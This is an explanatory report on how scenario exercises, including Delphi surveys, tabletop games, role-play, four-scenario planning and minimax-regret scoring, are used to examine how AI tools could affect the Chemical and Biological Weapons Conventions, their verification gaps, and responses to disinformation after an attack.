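# Scenario exercises on artificial intelligence and the chemical and biological weapons treaties

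## What do the chemical and biological weapons treaties ban, and where does AI touch them?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, ban biological and chemical weapons, and nearly every country belongs to both. Negotiators finished both treaties long before AI systems could explain a laboratory procedure or propose a new protein. Diplomats, scientists and researchers now use scenarios to consider how such systems could affect the two bans. A scenario describes a possible course of events to help people examine decisions, not to predict what will happen. Some groups discuss a scenario around a table, some survey experts about it, and some rehearse the diplomatic meeting that would follow. Most of these exercises focus on who checks that states keep their promises and what happens when one state accuses another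 of breaking them. The two treaties differ greatly on both points.

### The chemical treaty

The CWC forbids its members, the states parties, to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and obliges them to destroy any they have. Article II defines chemical weapons broadly. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals, and the precursors used to make them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

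Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, because whether a chemical is banned depends on its purpose rather than on the substance itself. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that prohibition is the default, and that the drafters chose this form to cover chemicals nobody had invented yet. Quantity matters too, since a drug company can easily justify a few grams of a very toxic compound in a research freezer but would struggle to justify a tonne.

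Compliance with a rule about purposes is hard to inspect, so the treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no peaceful use, according to the summary of the criteria in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses, and the controls get lighter as those uses increase. The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and which plants inspectors visit, though people often mistake them for a list of banned chemicals.

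The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs this system. Governments collect figures from their companies and declare them, and inspectors from the OPCW's Technical Secretariat visit the plants to check the declarations. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these routine visits as cooperative events in which inspectors "do not adopt an investigative approach". A state party that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another state party, which may not refuse. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

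The Secretariat can also investigate alleged use and send samples to a network of designated laboratories, but only when states have authorized it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says of alleged chemical attacks in Sudan that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative". Its power to name perpetrators is even more limited, because a 2018 decision of the states parties gave it a standing task to identify them only in Syria, and members would have to decide case by case for any other country.

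Syria is also the best evidence on how reliable declarations are. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a weapons programme. The Secretariat has since raised 26 problems with that declaration, only 7 of them settled by March 2026, and may still need to visit more than 100 locations. The chemical regime can therefore catch a false declaration, but in Syria this has taken years of work and, lately, a new government willing to open the archives.

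A Scientific Advisory Board of outside experts reports to the Director-General. The Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI on the Board's recommendation (OPCW, 2025). The group started in January 2025 and had its report ready by March 2026.

### A banned chemical that no inspector looks for

In February 2026 five European governments announced that their laboratories had found a lethal toxin in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. They concluded that he had been poisoned. The Russian government has long denied responsibility for his death. The toxin originally comes from a Latin American frog. Chemists learned to make it in the 1990s while looking for painkillers, but gave up on it because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one.

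In the same OPCW statement, the Director-General said that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm through its toxicity, whether it came from an animal or was made in a laboratory. The BWC can also apply, since it covers toxins.

Yet the frog toxin is on no schedule. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that Schedule 1 names only two toxins. A laboratory that held a few grams of the frog toxin would have had nothing to declare under the schedules, and routine inspections would not have reached it. Those inspections also cover some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk, but a small laboratory falls far below the threshold. The ban applied all along, but checking could begin only once somebody was suspicious, in this case after a death.

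Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because industry everywhere needs it, but armed forces have used it as a weapon in recent years.

States can add chemicals to the schedules, but the process is slow. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, they agreed to list the family of agents used, which specialists already knew about. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. This delay is the main reason AI systems that propose new molecules worry people in The Hague. A newly designed poison would not be on any schedule, although making it for use as a weapon would already be illegal.

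### The biological treaty

The BWC has only 15 articles and has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". This is the general purpose criterion again, but the BWC has no schedules. Article I does not mention use, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned it, but the states parties have since agreed that the BWC bans it too.

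The BWC lacks nearly everything the OPCW provides for the chemical treaty. It has no inspectors and no verification, meaning no agreed way to check that a state is keeping to the treaty. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have supplied both, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The permanent staff is an Implementation Support Unit of a handful of people in Geneva, to which the states parties added one post in 2022. Members also submit yearly forms, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. Nobody checks the forms, and many states skip them without penalty.

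Under Article V, a state with a complaint can consult the other party, directly or in a formal meeting of all the members. Under Article VI, it can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request. Russia tried both in 2022 with accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. The formal meeting ended without agreement, and the Council voted down Russia's draft resolution, with two votes for, three against and ten abstentions. Under Article VII, members promise to help a state that a violation has put in danger, but the Security Council must first decide that the danger exists. These articles appeal to people who design exercises because each contains a decision that real governments have seldom or never had to make, on evidence that would probably be poor.

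Article X of the BWC gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, describes this in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) as a key bargain in which states give up the weapons and accept controls, but the controls must not hold back their science. In a long-running dispute, some governments regard a refused export licence as a breach of that bargain, while others regard licensing as part of their duty not to help anyone build a weapon.

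Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have long decided everything by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. In December 2024 Russia blocked a plan for a special conference that would have created a standing source of scientific advice and a body for cooperation. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the Working Group trying to strengthen the treaty had five negotiating days left in September 2026 before reporting to a review conference in 2027.

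### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from the 1980s, is separate from both treaties. Any UN member can report a suspected chemical, biological or toxin attack, and the Secretary-General can send a team to investigate. The mechanism has no standing inspectorate, so the team comes from a roster of experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance.

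The Mechanism covers only alleged use, not secret laboratories or hidden stockpiles. The OPCW normally investigates alleged chemical weapons use when the country concerned belongs to the CWC, and assists the UN when it does not. It assisted the UN in Syria in 2013, shortly before Syria joined. The UN team, which included OPCW and World Health Organization experts, confirmed a large nerve agent attack near Damascus but had no mandate to say who was behind it.

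Biology has no equivalent of the OPCW to take over an investigation, so the Mechanism matters more there, but it is less practised in biological cases. Its best-known missions all concerned chemicals. A disease outbreak would be harder to investigate, because investigators would first have to establish whether there had been an attack.

### Four kinds of AI tool

"AI" covers several quite different things in this debate, and a claim about one is often wrong about another.

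A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on text, such as the familiar chatbots, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. LLMs matter for the treaties because they can explain specialist material to non-specialists and help them when they get stuck.

A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as protein or whole-genome sequences, and predicts how a biological system will behave or designs a new one. Researchers use these tools to look for vaccines and enzymes. Users of the older tools need to know a lot of biology already.

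Synthesis-planning software does a comparable job for chemists. The chemist specifies a molecule, and the program works backwards through known types of reaction until it reaches materials the chemist can obtain. Drug companies value it because planning a route by hand can take an expert days.

The fourth kind is the automated laboratory, where machines run experiments, often for a client in another city. Software may choose each new experiment based on the results of the last. The divisions between the four kinds are weakening because an LLM can now operate the other three for a user. Someone who could not have run a design tool alone may be able to ask for its output in plain English.

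### Where the tools meet the treaties

Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, argues that both treaties are about purpose rather than particular agents or technologies, so a weapon is equally illegal whether or not AI played any part in it. AI's practical effects are harder to judge than the legal position, and they are both helpful and harmful.

Development gets most of the attention, and the main concern is usually called uplift, the extra ability that an AI tool gives someone. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum, in his part of Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), separates two kinds of user. A terrorist group has little money and less expertise, and is unlikely to spend either on inventing a new agent. It might instead use AI for instruction. A government already has chemists, and might disguise a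 weapons project as a drug company using AI for drug discovery. Blum adds that past groups have failed at the stages that come after making an agent. Sundaram makes a similar point about biology, where much of the skill is manual and hard to learn from written instructions. Automation could reduce that obstacle, so automated laboratories are relevant here as well as chatbots.

How easily inspectors can detect a chemical weapons programme depends on its scale. A programme meant for the battlefield needs special munitions, storage and trained troops, and according to Blum, the CWC's inspectors are best at detecting this kind, whatever software the chemists used. A few grams made for an assassination leave hardly any trace. AI could also help with monitoring. Pharmaceutical manufacturers already use it to spot anomalies in their records, and Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing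 Biological Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that national regulators could monitor high-containment laboratories in the same way. They are much more cautious about using AI to find secret weapons programmes or to verify the BWC, which they call largely untested and in some cases politically contentious.

AI's help with declarations would be more modest and would probably come sooner. Smith and colleagues propose software that checks a country's BWC forms for inconsistencies before submission, and software that helps exporters work out whether a product needs a licence. As of March 2026, they knew of no state that had used AI for its BWC reporting. The CWC presents the same difficulty that the frog toxin exposed, because declarations follow lists and design software is good at proposing chemicals that are on no list.

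Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. AI could help investigators compare a sample with known sources or look for signs of genetic engineering. It could also help an attacker or a hostile government flood an investigation with forged documents and false stories. The accused state could easily dismiss a finding that rests on a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, and that state or an ally may hold a veto in the Security Council.

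The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on trust between states. If rich countries check declarations with tools that others cannot afford, the others may not accept the results. Smith and colleagues therefore want access to such tools to count as part of the cooperation that Article X promises. Limits on who may use the most capable biological design tools would raise problems under the same article, and governments that already object to refused export licences can be expected to object to these limits too.

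## How is a scenario exercise built, and what can each kind show?

A government that expects a dispute over access to biological design tools can prepare by questioning a few dozen experts, commissioning a short story, or gathering its diplomats to respond to an angry letter from a fictional neighbouring country. All of these are called scenario exercises, but they are useful for answering different questions, and a reader who misses the difference can easily mistake an invented event for a forecast.

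### Exploring, testing and forecasting

An exploratory exercise starts from the question "what might we face?" The scenario does not have to be likely. For example, an outbreak begins, one government blames another, and the main evidence is an AI model's analysis of a sample. The exercise succeeds if participants find a problem none of them had anticipated, such as the company behind the model refusing to let the accused state examine the model.

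A test starts from an existing rule or plan and checks whether it would work. For example, an organiser can invent a state that asks for help under Article VII of the BWC and follow how the request is handled. Tests give much better evidence of failure than of success. If officials in the health and foreign ministries each think the other ministry sends the request, the gap is real even if the scenario is implausible. A request that goes through smoothly shows only that the procedure worked in one scenario.

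Forecasting means estimating how likely something is, preferably as a probability that people can later compare with what happened. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide for officials from the UK Government Office for Science, and *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) both distinguish this from exploring a range of possible futures. Most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable as the system changes over time. Biological attacks are rare and AI's part in one would be new, so forecasters have hardly any trend to project.

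A scenario with a named company, a date and a leaked email is easier to believe than a bare outline, but it is less likely to happen because every added detail also has to come true.

### The kinds of exercise

| Kind | What goes in | What people do | What comes out | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | A single "what if" and the known facts | Reason through the consequences | An argument that something is possible | Exploring |
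| Written scenario or fiction | Research and imagination | Write, read and discuss a story | A picture of one or more possible futures | Exploring |
| Horizon scan | News, journals, tips from specialists | Collect and sort early signs of change | A short list of things to watch | Exploring |
| Delphi study | A question and a panel of experts | Answer anonymously in several rounds | Ranked issues, sometimes probabilities | Exploring; forecasting, with caution |
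| Tabletop exercise | A crisis in stages, often with real plans | Discuss what they would do at each stage | Decisions, reasons and gaps | Exploring and testing |
| Simulated institution | Real rules of procedure and assigned countries | Negotiate, object and decide | An agreed text, or a failure to agree | Testing and exploring |
| Field exercise | Staff, equipment and a mock site | Carry out the work | Timings, mistakes and results | Testing |

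One person can produce a thought experiment or story at little cost. Researchers at Sussex, for example, have written scenarios for the two treaties. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) attributes fiction's distortions partly to the need to entertain and partly to the pressure to give AI a body, usually a robot's. Authors also seldom face consequences for getting the future wrong. The need to entertain is a particular problem for treaty scenarios, because the BWC's consensus rule makes it quite likely that a meeting will end without agreement after one delegation objects, and such a meeting makes a poor story.

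In a horizon scan, a group of people read widely and each write a page a week on something new, why it matters and how it relates to the policy. Ten people produce about sixty pages in six weeks. The group then places the findings on a grid of likelihood against impact and chooses perhaps four to eight for the final report. The scan can only find what somebody in the group reads, so the Government Office for Science advises looking beyond sources in English.

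### The Delphi method

A Delphi study gathers expert opinion without a meeting, because the most senior or most talkative person tends to dominate meetings. The Government Office for Science recommends a varied panel of 12 to 16 people and three rounds of questions. In the first round, each expert gives about ten answers to an open question, such as which developments in AI will matter most for the BWC. The organisers merge the duplicates and send everybody the combined list. In the second round, each expert picks the ten most important items, and the organisers count the votes. The top 40 per cent or so go into a third round, in which the experts rate each one for importance and perhaps urgency. The process takes three to six months.

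Answers stay anonymous throughout, so a junior scientist can contradict a famous one without repercussions. In many Delphi studies, panelists also see the group's scores between rounds and can revise their own. Some panels end close to consensus, but others stay divided, which can be more useful because it shows where the evidence is weak or the experts' values differ. For this reason, the toolkit warns against reporting only the highest-scoring items.

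Organisers can ask a Delphi panel for probabilities, which produces a forecast of sorts, but it is still only a record of opinion. Avin points out that surveys show what people think but not why, and that all the estimates could be wrong in the same way. Growing agreement from round to round doesn't rule out a shared error, because the experts may only be moving towards one another's answers.

### Around the table and in the field

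In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator reveals the story in stages, called moves, and the participants say what they would do before they learn what happens next. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) sets out such a sequence for an AI-driven propaganda campaign. It opens with an ambiguous trigger, builds pressure to react, and ends with a review after the event. At each stage, the participants state how confident they are and what evidence would change their minds. The paper also proposes running the story under three different methods of analysis and comparing the decisions. This helps because an organiser with one group and one method has nothing to compare the result with.

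Scenario exercises differ in who decides what the participants' actions lead to. In the simplest games nobody does, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). The players read a prompt, answer questions about it and discuss their answers, all within an hour or two. In a tabletop exercise the facilitator usually decides. Larger games may have a separate team of referees, known as a white cell. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

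The facilitator's beliefs become part of the result. Suppose the players ask the UN Security Council to investigate an outbreak, and the facilitator decides that a permanent member vetoes the request. The veto may be realistic, but the exercise provides no new evidence that a member would cast it. The exercise can provide evidence about how players respond to a veto, because the facilitator didn't decide their response.

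In a simulated institution, the referee has less to decide because the real rules of procedure settle many questions. In a mock BWC meeting, one player's objection is enough to block a proposal, as in Geneva. The players still have to guess what instructions a real government would send. Field exercises involve the least guesswork. An inspection team that collects samples at a mock site and takes them to a laboratory will learn how long the process takes and what equipment it forgot, but not whether a hostile government would have let it into the site.

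### What researchers have learned from role-play

In tabletop exercises and simulated institutions, participants usually play somebody else. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe over 30 such events about the future of AI, with between 3 and 70 participants. Players took roles such as president, defence minister or head of a technology company. A game usually ran for four to eight turns, each representing a year or two, in which players negotiated and then chose public and secret actions. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes using random numbers. To keep the play realistic but not overly cautious, the organisers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the real actor had only a 10 per cent chance of doing.

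Avin and colleagues take from earlier research a list of conditions that favour role-play: the outcome depends on several parties reacting to one another, the available choices are unclear, and many large organisations may have to work together. An accusation under the BWC fits these conditions very well, but role-play won't answer a question about what a particular AI tool can do.

The best evidence for role-play comes from research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, which the same paper summarises. They asked people to forecast the decisions that parties to a conflict would make. Experts and novices both did badly when they tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to the real decisions. So role-play can help forecast what the parties will decide once they are in a given situation, but not how likely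 the situation is to arise.

The game that grew out of these events, Intelligence Rising, has two teams playing states and two playing technology companies, all trying to build extremely powerful AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. No team in these games held back its most advanced system because of safety worries, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players came from backgrounds where people take such worries seriously. Competitive pressure may explain this, and so may the players' knowledge that the session will end in an hour and their wish to see what the system does.

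The evidence for these patterns is thin. The three facilitators who supplied the observations also designed the game, ruled on its outcomes and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge all this. An exercise can also turn out to be accurate when accuracy wasn't its purpose. The facilitators deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, to jolt the players, and the real pace turned out surprisingly close to the game's.

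Games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers seldom have enough of them to distinguish a pattern from chance. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) has AI models play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises, which makes thousands of games possible. However, the models differed systematically, so the outcome depends on which model is playing. Until someone shows that diplomats behave the same way, such games are better evidence of how AI models behave than of how crises unfold.

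### Building a set of scenarios

The exercises described so far need only one scenario. Planners who want to compare policies usually write several, and the most common method produces four. The Government Office for Science describes this method as a series of workshop steps, and the example used here to illustrate them is invented.

The exercise begins with a focal question, which sets the subject and the period. If the question is too narrow, the group will miss important changes. People who ask about the future of the car, for example, may overlook changes in how people travel. The usual advice is to look 10 to 20 years ahead, and never less than five. The invented group asks how BWC members should prepare for AI tools in biology over the next ten years.

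Next the group lists driving forces, the trends and pressures that will shape the answer. It goes through politics, economics, society, technology, law and the environment to avoid missing any. Each entry should have a direction, such as "more firms selling automated laboratory work" rather than just "automation". The group then sorts the list by importance and certainty. Forces that are important and fairly certain call for action now, whichever future occurs. The group builds the scenarios from the important but uncertain forces, and the toolkit recommends having at least ten of these.

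From these the group builds two axes, each running between opposite outcomes. The invented group's axes are whether capable AI tools are in few hands or many, and whether the states parties agree or are deadlocked. The axes should be independent, because otherwise some of the four combinations will be nearly impossible. These two are not fully independent, since states that agree might use their agreement to keep the tools in few hands. The invented group notices this but keeps the axes, as real groups often have to.

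Two axes also leave out a great deal, and some exercises use more. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop of about 30 people in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held it with the Canadian government. They started from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how far people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. They picked five combinations that brought out neglected dangers, rather than covering every combination, and told readers to ask "What if they occurred?" Three of the five involve AI far beyond human ability, but this does not mean that such AI has a 60 per cent chance of being developed.

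Once the axes are settled, the group writes a short account of each of the four worlds, covering who has power, what has changed and what daily work is like. The names should not reveal which world the group prefers. Small groups, one per scenario, then test the policy options by judging whether each would still work, need changes or become pointless. They may not change the scenario to save a policy they favour.

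The last step is the debrief, in which participants discuss what surprised them and where they disagreed. In a role-play, the facilitator also reveals any secret moves. Avin and colleagues consider the debrief crucial because players can use it to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

### Choosing between policies: an invented calculation

A group that has judged each policy in words may also want to score it. The invented group scores three options from 0 to 10 in each scenario. The first is a treaty advisory body, which would give BWC members standing scientific advice. The second is managed access, which would give the more powerful tools only to users who pass set checks. The third is waiting. The advisory body scores badly in a deadlock because the members would have to agree to set it up and use it. Managed access needs no consensus in Geneva, but it works less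 well once many people already have the tools.

The group doesn't know which scenario will happen, so it works out each option's regret in each one. Regret is the best score any option gets in that scenario minus the option's own score. The table gives the invented scores, with the regrets in brackets.

| Option | Few hands, agreement | Few hands, deadlock | Many hands, agreement | Many hands, deadlock | Largest regret |
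|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty advisory body | 8 (0) | 3 (4) | 7 (0) | 2 (2) | 4 |
| Managed access | 7 (1) | 7 (0) | 4 (3) | 4 (0) | 3 |
| Waiting | 6 (2) | 5 (2) | 1 (6) | 1 (3) | 6 |

In the scenario with few hands and deadlock, for example, the best score is 7, so the advisory body's score of 3 gives it a regret of 4. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. That option is managed access, whose largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for the advisory body and 6 for waiting.

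Economists call this minimax regret, and planners sometimes call it least worst regret. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, examines its use in deciding how much electricity capacity Great Britain should buy years in advance. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give two reasons for its appeal. Planners don't have to assign probabilities to the scenarios, which helps when those probabilities depend on other people's political decisions. A disaster that is equally bad under every policy also doesn't dominate the choice, because only the differences between policies count.

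Now suppose one member of the invented group argues that managed access would leak badly once many people have the tools, and persuades the others to lower its score in the third scenario from 4 to 2. Its regret in that scenario rises to 5, which is now its largest, so the advisory body, whose largest regret is 4, becomes the recommended option. A two-point change to one of the twelve scores has reversed the recommendation, even though the arithmetic was correct both times, because the result depends on scores that are people's judgements.

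The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Zachary proves that when the decision is how much of something to buy, and the costs curve in the usual way, two extreme scenarios determine the answer and the others make no difference unless they become more extreme than those two. The invented case is similar. If the scenario with few hands and deadlock is left out of the original scores, the advisory body wins, with a largest regret of 2 against 3 for managed access.

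Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option wins. For example, a full inspection treaty with scores of 5, 0, 9 and 0 could be added to the original table. Its largest regret is 7, so it cannot win. But its 9 raises the best score for many hands and agreement, which raises the regret of managed access there to 5, and the advisory body wins instead. Anderson and Zachary warn that this property lets people game the process. A delegation that disliked managed access could make it lose by proposing an option that could not win itself.

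The alternative is to estimate how likely each scenario is. If few hands and many hands are equally likely whether or not the states agree, managed access has the better average score when the chance of deadlock is above 40 per cent. The disputed change from 4 to 2, which reversed the regret ranking, only raises that threshold to 50 per cent. The scenarios cannot supply that probability, but they narrow a vague argument to one about a particular number. Anybody who has watched the BWC's consensus rule at work would probably put the chance of deadlock above 50 per cent, and so would favour managed access on either set of invented scores.

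## Which worries about AI have researchers turned into scenarios for both treaties?

Politicians usually describe the danger in general terms. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, opened a summit on AI safety in November 2023 by warning that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, gave a similar warning in Qatar on 5 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. Such warnings are of little use for designing an exercise because they leave out who wants the weapon, which obstacle AI removes for them, and what the treaties' members would then have to decide.

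The Harvard Sussex Program has tried to supply these details for both treaties together. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson of the University of Sussex formally founded it in 1990, after working together for two decades. Their quarterly bulletin carried detailed reports from the CWC negotiations, according to the Meselson Archive's *Harvard-Sussex Program*. The programme's researchers therefore had long experience of earlier alarms about these weapons when they turned to AI.

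### From anxieties to scenarios

The programme calls the worries "AI-anxieties". Ghionis, Hutton and colleagues (2023), in *AI-anxieties in the chemical and biological weapons prohibition regimes*, describe them as both real and imagined, because some concern what AI can do today and others what it might do later. They argue that many of these worries do not differ fundamentally from worries about other technologies, so governments do not need an entirely new set of institutions. They recommend that governments work out what they are afraid of and amend or add to existing frameworks accordingly.

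The fear that a chatbot could teach somebody to make a weapon fits this argument fairly well. People had the same fear about printed manuals and then about the internet, and criminal law applies regardless of where a plotter found the instructions. But a familiar danger can still become too large for the people who deal with it. Forgery is very old, for example, but an investigator who can check ten documents a week can't keep up when ten thousand arrive.

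The University of Sussex's *Calming the storm* describes a project by Joshua Moon and Alexander Ghionis, funded by the British Foreign Office. Many people who worked on the two treaties had concerns about AI that were either very general or limited to one very specific scenario. Moon and Ghionis interviewed experts in chemistry, biology, computer science, international policy and other fields to find out what worried each of them. They used the answers to develop an interpretative framework and a set of planning scenarios.

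Sundaram describes the programme's framework as classifying both what AI can do and how that might pose a risk. Separating the two is useful because one capability can cause several problems. For example, a system that writes fluent text could tutor a would-be attacker or forge a laboratory report.

The Sussex account describes the worries behind the scenarios but not the scenarios themselves. One worry is that AI will make specialist knowledge easier to get. Another is that an attacker could rehearse an attack in a computer simulation of a real place. The others are that, after an attack, AI might make the weapon harder to trace or fill the news with false accounts. For each scenario, the researchers also want to know whether existing laws and institutions would cope.

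The team uses a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in repeated rounds, to ask experts how well prepared existing mechanisms are for the scenarios, what would improve them, and who would have to act. As of December 2026, the team does not appear to have published the size of the panel, the number of rounds or any results. Moon and Ghionis say that much existing regulation "holds promise" against the events people fear, but they base this on the interviews.

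Other surveys do not fill the gap because they cover different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, conducted in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They placed false information, along with weapons and cyberattacks, among the five most severe likely harms of the next five years. This gives some support to the choice of subjects at Sussex, but the ratings don't show whether the OPCW could handle a forged video of a chemical attack. *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), an expert survey from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, covers both kinds of weapon. Its headings are "Incremental Gains, Not A Revolution" for chemical weapons and "New Efficiencies, Old Hurdles" for biological weapons. Both fit the view that AI mostly adds to existing problems, though they concern the making of weapons and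 not the response to them.

When the Delphi results appear, it will matter a good deal who was on the panel, because people who have spent their careers on a treaty may overrate it, and AI specialists may never have seen how slowly treaty meetings work.

Researchers rely on expert opinion here partly because direct tests are difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a study of whether AI helps people develop weapons could itself break national security laws or the two treaties. Researchers therefore often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones in their tests, and governments keep much of the relevant data secret.

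### What AI might change for a weapons programme

Ghionis (2025), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, told the CWC's members in The Hague that they should look well beyond the laboratory, the focus of most discussion of AI and weapons. The issues raised range from the radicalisation of an attacker to the disinformation that follows an attack. Ghionis sets out four long-standing challenges for the treaty and asks how AI affects each.

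"Perceptions of utility" is the worry that chemical weapons will start to look more useful, perhaps because AI seems to make them faster, more precise or easier to deny. "Circumvention and proliferation" covers new routes around existing controls. "Creeping legitimisation" means that activities near the edge of the ban gradually come to seem normal. For example, the CWC allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments argued for years about what this exception covered. In 2021 the members decided that it did not cover spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system. A company that used AI to design supposedly safer chemicals for the police could reopen that argument without anybody admitting to a weapons programme.

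The meaning of the remaining challenge, "normative divergence", has changed. In *Keeping Pace with Advances in AI and Converging Technologies*, Ghionis and Lele (2024) used the term to mean the danger that regions with different technology and different approaches to AI would come to differ in their commitment to the ban. In the 2025 version, it means that AI might lead states and other actors to reconsider the strategic value of a chemical weapons capability, which is hard to distinguish from perceptions of utility. The earlier meaning is more useful to a scenario writer because it suggests a dispute that diplomats would recognise, in which countries with advanced AI and countries without it no longer see the treaty the same way.

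The requests to governments changed as well. In 2024 Ghionis and Lele wanted the OPCW to review its partnerships with industry, bring new technology into verification and hold more focused workshops with civil society. In 2025 Ghionis asked states for voluntary funding so that the OPCW's Technical Secretariat could run a programme of work on specific technical questions.

The four challenges concern the chemical treaty, but the programme also has a framework for both chemical and biological weapons. Ghionis (2025) presented it in *Towards a broader view* at a London biosecurity conference in October 2025. Its two parts are the "Web of Acquisition" and the "AI Impact Dimensions". The framework is meant to help users map how the parts of an attempt to acquire a weapon affect one another, and find where AI may alter the actor's motivation, the feasibility of the attempt or its visibility to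 others. Ghionis offers it as a way to bring out assumptions early, not as a risk assessment or a source of policy proposals.

In an invented case, a government wants to kill an opponent abroad and deny it. AI may increase its motivation if officials believe, even wrongly, that a newly designed chemical could not be traced to them. AI changes feasibility less, because the government already employs chemists and still has to make the substance and get it to the victim. Visibility is already low, since a small quantity of an unlisted chemical gives routine inspectors nothing to look for. AI could raise it slightly if staff use a commercial service that keeps records.

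AI has hardly changed what this government can do, but the government is more tempted to try because it believes nobody will find out. Limits on design software would therefore miss much of the problem. It might help more to show, publicly and often, that laboratories can identify unfamiliar poisons and that investigators can link them to a culprit.

The same exercise gives a different result for a small terrorist group. Its members may already be willing but lack the skill, so feasibility is the factor to watch, and the police are more likely than an international inspector to notice them. The framework has no weights or scores, so two analysts could fill it in for the same group and disagree about how dangerous AI makes the group, though they could see which assumption they disagreed about.

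### A polluted information environment

A government can use AI to damage either treaty without making a weapon. Moon and Ghionis worry that AI will produce and spread convincing false information about an attack, including deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Investigators would then find it harder to establish the truth, and states would trust one another less. The UK government's *Eroding norms and emerging threats* (2025) says denial and disinformation already hinder attribution.

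The effect of AI forgeries on an investigation depends on which evidence it needs. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, lists the evidence behind one OPCW finding on who carried out an attack: remnants of munitions, samples, testimony and documents. AI can forge a document or a video of a witness fairly easily, but it cannot put a breakdown product of a nerve agent into somebody's blood. Physical samples therefore become more valuable as forgeries improve, provided that investigators can show who held each sample from the moment of collection. However, false information can do a lot of harm before investigators reach the site.

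In one invented case, two neighbouring countries are fighting, and people in a border town fall ill. Dozens of videos appear within hours, some genuine, some from an earlier war and some generated by AI. One government accuses the other of a chemical attack, and the accused government replies that its accuser staged it.

Other governments must now decide whether to support an investigation. If journalists prove that three of the videos are fake, a government that wants to protect the accused has a respectable reason to wait, even though the patients are real. Many traces of a chemical fade, so waiting risks losing evidence. The accused may also dismiss the genuine videos as fakes, an effect that some researchers call the liar's dividend. The forgers only needed to create doubt, without convincing anyone of a particular story.

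A challenge inspection under the CWC would put even more pressure on the decision. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, and can do so if three quarters of its members judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The negotiators chose a short deadline so that a guilty state could not use the delay to clean up. In the scenario, delegations would have those 12 hours to judge a request whose supporting material might be partly synthetic. The high threshold favours going ahead. It is probably better to err in that direction, because inspectors on site can learn more than delegates watching videos in The Hague.

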